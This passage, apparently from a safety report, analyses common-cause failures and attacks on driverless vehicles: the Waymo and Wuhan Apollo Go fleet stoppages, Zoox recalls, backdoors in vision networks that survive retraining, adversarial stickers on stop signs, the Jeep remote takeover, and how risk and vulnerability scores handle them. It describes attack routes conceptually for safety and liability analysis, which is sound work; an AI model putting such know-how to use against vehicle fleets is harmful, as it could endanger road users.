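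Such a queue grows quickly once requests arrive faster than people can answer them. Suppose staff answer 20 requests a minute and 30 arrive (again, invented figures). After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask for help will wait half an hour. Each request is sensible on its own and causes trouble only because every car follows the same rule on the same evening.

Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order. This is hard for a system that handles each car separately. Smith also asks what would have happened if the power cut had disabled mobile communications too. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should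 now demand proof that robotaxi companies can handle an earthquake.

The communications failure came three months later in Wuhan, where Baidu runs its largest driverless service. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police began receiving calls about Apollo Go cars blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were involved, and police said nobody was hurt (Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by system failure, police say*).

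凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese article published 100 days later, gives the fullest account of the cause. It reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and followed a rule to stop where they were. Some stopped on ring roads, and several vehicles ran into the back of stopped cars. One passenger spent almost two hours on an elevated road, unable to get help through the car's emergency button. This explanation fits what witnesses saw, but it is not official. In September, Baidu still had not published the cause or said what it had repaired, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

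The common cause in both cities was a cautious rule that relied on a remote service. As far as is publicly known, no neural network misread anything. An attacker may find such a rule easier to target than a neural network, because interrupting the service could stop every car. The tampering alarms described earlier could create the same weakness in a fleet whose cars halt at every alarm. Anything that set off the alarms across a city, even an unusual dust storm, would stop all the cars at once.

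About 100 cars stopped in Wuhan, far fewer than the 2,500 in the Manhattan estimate, and the city's streets stayed connected. The stoppage was still serious because some of the cars stopped on ring roads, and it was partly luck that the collisions injured nobody.

### Suspension, repair and retesting

Waymo paused its service in the affected area during the power cut, then sent its fleet an update with more information about outages. Baidu suspended its service throughout Wuhan on 1 April and resumed it only in August, in outlying districts. The stoppage also affected Baidu's competitors, because China froze robotaxi permits for several months. *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) reports that Momenta, another developer, received a test licence for Shenzhen only after the freeze. A draft national standard completed in June would require a car to handle lost communications safely by itself.

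In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its software must file a recall, even if no car goes to a garage. Zoox's July 2026 recall shows how quickly this can happen. The dates come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) and its earlier version.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 April | Zoox installs the software on its public-road fleet |
| 20 June | An empty robotaxi drives into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, brakes hard, steers away and stops |
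| 22 June | Zoox starts looking for the cause and developing an update |
| 25 June | Zoox notifies the regulator |
| 7 July | Zoox's safety committee decides on a recall |
| 8 July | Zoox files the recall, with temporary measures to keep cars away from fires |
| 15 July | All 105 cars have the updated software |

Zoox finished the repair 25 days after the incident, and the flawed software had been on the road for 83 days. The company found only one event of this kind but estimated that 100% of the cars had the defect, as expected when they all run the same software. It could update them all quickly because it owns and operates every one. A carmaker with a million customers has to wait for them to install an update, and some will put it off.

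A recall date may not show when the danger ended, because a company can fix a fault before filing the recall. According to NHTSA, Zoox had corrected an earlier fault, which made its cars brake needlessly hard, by 7 November 2024, but filed the recall on 13 March 2025. In December 2025 it updated the whole fleet three days before filing a recall for cars that crossed lane lines unnecessarily.

The filings do not show whether Zoox retrained a network. To fix a flawed network, engineers typically collect examples of what it got wrong, add them to the training data and train it again. Because retraining changes weights throughout the network, it can introduce errors in situations the old version handled well, so engineers also have to repeat the old tests. Checking that the repair worked takes many trials. If a network used to fail in one smoky scene out of ten, engineers need 29 scenes in a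 row without a failure to be 95% confident that the new rate is lower. If it used to fail in one scene out of 10,000, they need about 30,000.

After an attack, the company would also have to find out how the attacker got in. Going back to the previous version removes a corrupted update, but not a backdoor that has been there for years. Retraining may not remove it either. *BadNets* found that a backdoor in a network for American road signs still reduced accuracy after the network was retrained on Swedish ones. If the company cannot tell which data or supplier to trust, it may have to train a new network from scratch while its cars stay parked.

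An attacker could also do harm by getting a fleet suspended. A single convincing demonstration could lead a regulator to suspend every car in it, including those that would never have encountered the trigger. General Motors gave up on Cruise's robotaxis after an accident involving one of them.

### Who is liable

The attacker is responsible for the harm, but victims may never identify the attacker, and few attackers could pay for thousands of damaged cars. Most claims would therefore go to the companies that make and operate the cars. Zoox builds its vehicles, writes their software and operates the fleet, so an injured person would not have to work out which company to sue. In other fleets, the carmaker, the software developer, the supplier of training data and the taxi operator may be separate companies, and each can blame the others.

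New EU rules make it harder for a company to avoid liability by blaming the criminal who carried out an attack. Directive 2024/2853 covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. It keeps the manufacturer of a defective product fully liable to the victim even if someone else's actions contributed to the damage. In the United States, liability varies by state, and a court would probably ask whether the company could have foreseen the attack, which becomes harder to deny with each published experiment.

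With driver assistance, the person at the wheel may share the blame. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash and the driver, who had been using Autopilot, two-thirds responsible. This division makes less sense for a fleet-wide flaw. If thousands of drivers failed to correct the same error on the same day, it would be hard to argue that each had been careless.

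Insurance works badly for common-cause failures. An insurer of the first fleet in the example above pays for about one failure a day and can set its premiums accordingly. An insurer of the second has the same average loss, but it probably goes years without a claim and then receives 10,000 at once. It needs far larger reserves, so it will charge more or exclude such events from the policy.

Much of the cost of a mass stoppage never leads to a compensation claim. Courts in many countries do not compensate people for time lost in traffic unless they also suffered injury or property damage. Public funds usually pay for the police officers and firefighters who clear the roads, and Smith argues that this in effect subsidises the companies in cities such as San Francisco and Austin.

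## How the severity compares with conventional software failures

A failure's severity class depends on what the component controls, not on how engineers built it. If a neural network or a hand-written program can turn a car's steering hard over at motorway speed, the worst credible result is a fatal crash, and the failure belongs in class S3. If either could only show the driver a wrong speed limit, the class would be much lower. Replacing a program with a network makes the worst outcome more severe only if the network also gets more control, for example if it can apply the brakes when the old program could only warn the driver.

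### The Boeing 737 MAX

Conventional software has contributed to hundreds of deaths. In 2018 and 2019, a flight control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft until they crashed, killing 346 people (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020).

Boeing added MCAS because the aircraft's new engines tended to raise the nose at high angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). MCAS read this angle from a single sensor. If the reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. If the pilots reversed the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

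On the first flight, Lion Air 610, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew countered each push, but the last few only partly, and all 189 people aboard died. On Ethiopian Airlines 302, the sensors differed by 59 degrees, and all 157 people aboard died.

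Boeing had classed unintended MCAS activation as "major", two grades below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. It tested this in a simulator by moving the tail, but did not simulate the sensor fault that would cause the movement. The test pilots therefore never faced the other effects of a bad sensor that the accident crews had to handle all at once, such as a shaking control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, another crew had the same fault, switched off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely.

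The low severity class also affected the design. The rules allow major failures 10,000 times as often as catastrophic ones. They also don't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, so classifying the failure as catastrophic would have ruled out relying on one sensor. In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2022) listed the single sensor as a safety issue, along with the repeated commands and how far MCAS could move the tail. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) also blamed Boeing's lack of transparency and weak oversight by the FAA, so the software was only part of the cause.

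A flaw in less powerful software on the same aircraft had a very different outcome. CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* describes a fault, reported in September 2026, that could switch off the automated flight guidance during an aborted landing. Pilots can fly the climb that follows by hand. The FAA soon decided that the fault was not a hazard (Johnsson, 2026, *FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn’t a safety hazard*).

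### The Jeep takeover and the Airbus recall

In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over a mobile phone network. According to *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), a software vulnerability notice from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center, they could disable the transmission, and at low speed they could stop the engine, slam on the brakes or disable them. They could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse.

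Matthews (2015) reported in *Jeep Hack* that Fiat Chrysler recalled roughly 1.4 million vehicles. The company's notice to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, warned that an intruder could end up "causing a crash without warning". The company said it knew of no malicious hack. On 23 July it had the mobile network block the connection, which protected cars before their owners did anything.

The Airbus case involved no attacker. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, from the French accident investigation agency BEA, reports that the autopilot corrected the movement after four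 or five seconds.

Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in the A320's flight controls. Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that a high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and that a recent software update had made one of the aircraft's flight control computers more vulnerable to this. The fix for most aircraft was to restore the previous version. Airbus (2025) reported on 1 December that fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the work.

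The injuries were minor, but the worst credible outcome was catastrophic. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the same malfunction could move the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, far enough to break the aircraft's structure. In the earlier tests on driving networks, flipped bits in the weights caused crashes in much the same way. Conventional software and neural networks both depend on memory that radiation or an intruder can alter.

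### Breaking in or fooling the camera

An intruder who controls a vehicle's computer can usually do more than someone who fools its camera. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving*, a 2022 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Tencent's Keen Security Lab remotely broke into a Tesla's computer and turned the steering wheel, then later used stickers to lead the car towards the oncoming lane.

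Road stickers that mislead a car's vision system and a remote intrusion into its software could both cause a head-on collision. The stickers work only on one stretch of road, whereas an intruder can choose the moment and the direction, and can try again from another country if the first attempt fails. The false image must also affect tracking and planning, where many attacks lose their effect, while an intruder may be able to send commands directly to the steering.

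A memory flaw in the ordinary code around a network can give an attacker more power than a sticker in the camera's view, because it could let the attacker rewrite the whole image before the network receives it, while a sticker changes only the part it covers. Deep learning therefore adds new ways to cause a crash, but the crash is no worse than one an intruder could already cause.

### Triggers outside the vehicle

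Miller and Valasek needed access to the Jeep's computer, and Fiat Chrysler could close the connection they had used. Someone who uses a sticker to fool a car's camera doesn't need that access, so passwords and encryption can't prevent the attack. The carmaker also can't block the car's view of the road, which it needs to drive.

False inputs from outside can also mislead conventional software. False satellite signals can mislead a hand-written navigation program, and a false reading from a single sensor contributed to each of the two fatal 737 MAX crashes. The traffic cones that stopped driverless cars in San Francisco probably worked because of a hand-written rule.

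The attack may also require an earlier break-in. The JRC says that attackers can design misleading signs without knowing how a network works inside, but they need access to the car's computer to watch the network's outputs. They can do this in private on their own car, for as long as they like. Because they don't tamper with the victim's car, the carmaker's intrusion alarms may not go off.

A clearer difference is the number of possible inputs. An angle sensor that reads from −90 to 90 degrees in steps of 0.1 has 1,801 possible values, and engineers can test a program on every one. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are about 10^7,398 possible images. Nearly all are noise, but engineers cannot test even all those that look like road signs. An attacker can therefore search for errors among far more images than engineers can test.

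### Wrong answers without a warning

When a conventional program fails, it often stops, runs late or produces an impossible value, such as a speed of minus 400 km/h. Simple checks can catch these failures and switch to a backup. A network that misreads a sign normally outputs a valid label on time, so these checks would miss the error.

A network that misreads a sign may still report high confidence. A typical network gives each label a score *z* and converts the scores into percentages with the formula *p*ᵢ = e^*z*ᵢ / Σe^*z*ⱼ, where the sum runs over all the labels. Suppose a network scores "stop" at 8, "end of speed limit" at 2, and the other labels negligibly. Its confidence in "stop" is 1/(1 + e^−6), or 99.8%. If a sticker swaps the two scores, the network reports "end of speed limit" with the same 99.8% confidence. The percentage measures how far the top score is ahead of the others,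 not whether the answer is right. The JRC produced this misreading with a sticker but did not publish the scores.

Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2023), in *Safety-critical computer vision*, tested an attack that searched for wrong answers with at least 99% confidence. They also tested a defence that withholds an answer if the network is less than 50% confident. This defence had the best accuracy of any they tried, partly because withheld answers did not count as errors. But when they measured failures against time, it did worse than no defence, because a withheld answer can mean an undetected object.

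Conventional software can also fail silently, as MCAS did when it gave no warning of its own error. It treated a false angle reading exactly like a true one, and the alarms the crews received were about other effects of the bad sensor. On the JetBlue flight, the autopilot stayed on throughout. The difference is one of degree, because neural networks normally fail silently and engineers have to add a separate monitor to catch the errors. In the runway tests described earlier, even three monitors missed about half of them.

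### Requirements that engineers can trace

DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, contains the tracing rules that neural networks cannot satisfy in the usual way. For the most critical software, it also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. For example, if a program lowers the landing gear only when the speed is low and the pilot has moved the lever, engineers have to show that changing either condition alone can change whether the gear lowers.

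Code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a test runs, tells engineers little about a neural network because the network's code contains few branches. The program multiplies and adds the same way for every image, so a test with one photograph of a stop sign may run nearly every line. Coverage would then be almost complete, but the engineers still wouldn't know how the network will handle the next photograph.

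But tracing can show only that software meets its specification, not that the specification is right. It would not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes, because MCAS did what its designers had specified and the specification was wrong. The A320 update was also conventional flight software. Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, suspects that the update added a function that the other flight computers did not cross-check.

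Tracing is more useful once something has gone wrong. Boeing's engineers could find the rules that made MCAS dangerous and rewrite them. The revised software compares both sensors and acts only once each time the angle gets too high. It also cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can counter with the control column. Engineers can inspect and test each of these changes, but retraining a network doesn't give them a similar list of changes.

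### Finding the cause afterwards

According to the JRC, even experts find it hard to understand why an AI system made a particular decision, which makes it harder to decide who is liable for an accident. Failures in conventional software can be just as hard to explain.

Airbus pointed to intense solar radiation as the cause of the JetBlue incident, but Belgium's solar research centre, SIDC, noted that no burst of solar particles was under way at the time and reported that most specialists considered a cosmic ray more likely. In May 2026, Daniels wrote that outsiders could still only guess at the exact cause. Such faults are hard to trace because a flipped bit disappears when the computer overwrites it, and engineers cannot make the same particle strike again.

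SIDC compares the incident with Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 that dived over the Indian Ocean in 2008, injuring more than 100 people. Investigators found the weakness in the flight control software that let false sensor data through, but they never established what had made the data false.

A network can be easier to investigate in one respect, because engineers who have the camera images and the exact weights can rerun it and get the same wrong answer each time. They can also cover parts of an image to see which part caused the error, as researchers did with the painted strip that misled TaxiNet.

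This method identifies the trigger, but it doesn't explain why the network learned to follow the strip or show whether a different strip would have the same effect. It also works only if the vehicle saved its images.

### Why a failure rate says little about an attacker

A target such as one failure in a billion flight hours averages over all the conditions a vehicle is likely to meet, but an attacker chooses the conditions. In the taxiing tests described earlier, deliberately chosen disturbances took the aircraft off the runway, although the system would have appeared safe if tested only with random disturbances of the same size.

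Predictions based on failure rates also tend to rely on the future resembling the past. A worn part failing on one aircraft does not make the same part more likely to fail on another, but people copy attacks that work. Nobody could have predicted from the driving record of San Francisco's robotaxis how many people would put traffic cones on them in the summer of 2023.

An estimate of the danger from attacks therefore has to include what attackers do. One simple way to write it is

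*R* = *N* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *H*,

where *R* is the expected harm per year, *N* is the number of attempts, *p*₁ is the chance that the attack reaches the network, *p*₂ is the chance that it causes an error that reaches the controls, and *H* is the average harm when that happens.

Suppose someone puts up altered stop signs around a city, and cars with a vulnerable network approach them 10,000 times in a year before workers remove the signs. Each approach counts as one attempt. In half of the approaches, a parked van, darkness or rain hides the altered pattern from the camera, so *p*₁ is 0.5. For *p*₂, Wang and colleagues estimate 6.6% of approaches for RP2, one of the published attacks. If one in 1,000 missed stops kills someone, *H* is 0.001 deaths. All these numbers except the 6.6% are invented.

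The expected harm is 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.066 × 0.001, or 0.33 deaths a year, from about 330 missed stops. RP2's component-level success rate was 56.8% of frames, and using that rate as *p*₂ would give 2.8 deaths, more than eight times too many. But the attacks that Wang and colleagues redesigned made simulated cars run the stop sign in about 70% of approaches, and a *p*₂ of 0.7 raises the estimate to 3.5 deaths. The 0.066 and 0.7 values both assume that the attacker has a full copy of the network, so the risk from an attacker without one would probably be lower.

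The same formula works for a break-in, with *p*₁ as the chance of getting into the vehicle's computer. Suppose somebody tries once a year to send a malicious update to an entire fleet, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting in, and that an intruder who gets in is certain to reach the controls and cause 500 deaths. The expected harm is 1 × 0.001 × 1 × 500, or 0.5 deaths a year, which is more than the 0.33 in the original example of altered signs.

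The formula's biggest weakness is that its terms affect each other. If carmakers reduce *p*₂ for altered signs, attackers may switch to something else. If a video of a successful attack spreads online, *N* may rise a hundredfold in a week. The formula can show which term matters most, but it cannot predict how many people will die.

### Adversarial noise as a worst case

Meyers and colleagues tried to estimate a worst-case failure rate by measuring a network's errors under attack instead of waiting for accidents. They argue that dust, glare, rain and failing sensors also disturb images, and will sometimes do so in the same way an attack would. If a network's error rate under attack is its maximum, its error rate in ordinary bad conditions must be between that and its error rate on clean images.

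They trained ResNet, a widely used type of image network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of objects, and a simpler network on handwritten digits. They tested eight attacks against a range of defences in hundreds of settings, using 100 images each time. Some attacks changed the whole image slightly, while others changed a few pixels or added a patch. Most attacks used detailed information about the network, but one used only its final answers and worked about as well.

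The researchers defined the failure rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the computing time in seconds. Under attack, this was roughly 100 failures per second for ResNet and 0.1 for the digit network. Their limit for life-threatening failures was one per billion seconds, or about one in 32 years of continuous operation. ResNet's rate was about 100 billion times that limit. None of the defences helped against every attack, and all reduced accuracy on clean images.

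The limit of one failure per billion seconds is doubtful, although the conclusion that every tested ResNet was inadequate does not depend on its exact value. A table in the same paper gives a limit at least 1,000 times stricter for the most dangerous systems. The table is close to the international standard for safety electronics, IEC 61508, whose strictest level allows at most one failure per 100 million hours. The per-second figure may therefore come from a per-hour target.

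Measuring failures against computing time is a more serious problem. If a network gets 60 of 100 images wrong in half a second, its failure rate is 120 per second. On a computer ten times slower, it makes the same 60 errors, but its failure rate is 12 per second. The slower computer looks ten times safer, although a slow response could make a car less safe. Meyers and colleagues acknowledge that faster hardware raises the rate, and report that most of the apparent benefit of the defences came from their longer running times.

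The attack rate is also not an upper bound. The researchers acknowledge that their attacks may not be the fastest possible, so a better attacker could cause more failures. For accidental errors, the attack rate is probably much too high, because accidental changes to an image, such as a speck of dust, are not chosen to fool the network. The tests also cannot prove that a network is good enough. If a network made no errors on 100 attacked images, engineers could be 95% confident only that its error rate was below about 3%.

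Even without an attack, ResNet's error rate is far above any of the limits. It classified 99.83% of clean images correctly, which is 17 errors in 10,000, so a car that processed 20 such images a second would make an error about every half minute. However, a tracker would filter out most isolated errors of this kind, and the car would probably drive normally.

Meyers and colleagues left out external safeguards because they read the standards as requiring every component to meet the limit on its own. But ISO 26262, the standard for cars, lets engineers divide a level D requirement between two sufficiently independent parts, each developed to level B. A network with a separately checked safeguard could therefore meet a requirement that the network would fail alone.

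The bound is a fair warning against giving an unprotected network sole control of a vehicle, but not a fair estimate of how often the vehicle would crash. It also does not show whether networks are worse than the alternative. No hand-written program for recognising objects in photographs comes close to one error in a billion seconds either.

### How vulnerability scores rate these flaws

Security teams often rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each one from 0 to 10. For example, the Jeep flaw had a base score of 8.5 under an older version of the system, because an attacker could reach the car over a network and take complete control of the affected system. The score fell to 6.7 because Fiat Chrysler had released a fix and the only known attack was a demonstration.

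The final score was 6.2, which is usually labelled medium, although the flaw could have killed people in any of 1.4 million vehicles. This was the only score that took possible deaths into account. The threat to life raised the score from 6.7 to about 8.3 under the system's formula, but the scorer then entered "medium" for the share of systems that were vulnerable, which cut it by a quarter.

An altered stop sign fits this scoring system even less well. The scorer must first choose how the attacker reaches the vulnerable system, but none of the choices really applies because the attacker has not touched the car, logged in to it or used a network. The scorer must then decide whether misreading one sign is a partial or a complete loss of the system's integrity. In that version of CVSS, an attack that needs local access, is difficult and causes a partial loss scores 1.2. The same attack scores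 5.4 if the scorer counts the camera's view as network access and the loss as complete. Version 4.0, published in 2023, lets scorers mark a threat to human safety, but it still has no category for a roadside sign.

The CERT Coordination Center treats misclassification as a vulnerability in the learning method itself, and warns in a notice that the impact "varies widely" with the system that uses the network. The same weakness might cause a photograph to be mislabeled in one product and affect how a car steers in another, so no single severity score could be right for both.

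*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring and Householder, 2021) considers what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers, which security teams use to track individual vulnerabilities. It is hard to decide what counts as one flaw. If every network that an attacker can fool shared one number, a carmaker could not use it to work out what to fix, and giving each misleading image its own number would make the list endless. Numbering each trained model seems more practical, but carmakers retrain their models often, and each version may have slightly different weaknesses.

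Under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, assessors estimate how much effort an attack takes. In the standard's example scale, the assessor gives points for five kinds of difficulty and adds them up. The attack's feasibility is rated high for a total of 13 or less, medium for 14 to 19, low for 20 to 24, and very low for anything higher. The table applies the scale to the altered stop sign, with plausible but invented choices.

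| Difficulty | Designing a new pattern | Copying a published pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a day: 0 |
| Skill | Expert: 6 | None: 0 |
| Knowledge of the car | Strictly confidential: 11 | Public: 0 |
| Access to the target | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Ordinary: 0 | Ordinary: 0 |
| Total | 21 | 0 |
| Feasibility | Low | High |

The severity rating jumps from low to high as soon as somebody publishes a pattern that fools the network, even though the car has not changed. Ratings for conventional flaws also jump when attack software appears online, but a carmaker can often remove the flaw with an update. Retraining a network may only force attackers to find another pattern, after which the rating would jump again.

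The scale also has no points for how often an attack works. A pattern that makes a car miss one stop sign in 15 takes the same effort to copy as one that works every time, and gets the same rating. Like the other severity scales, the standard rates one vehicle at a time, so a flaw in a single Jeep gets the same safety rating as a flaw in 1.4 million.
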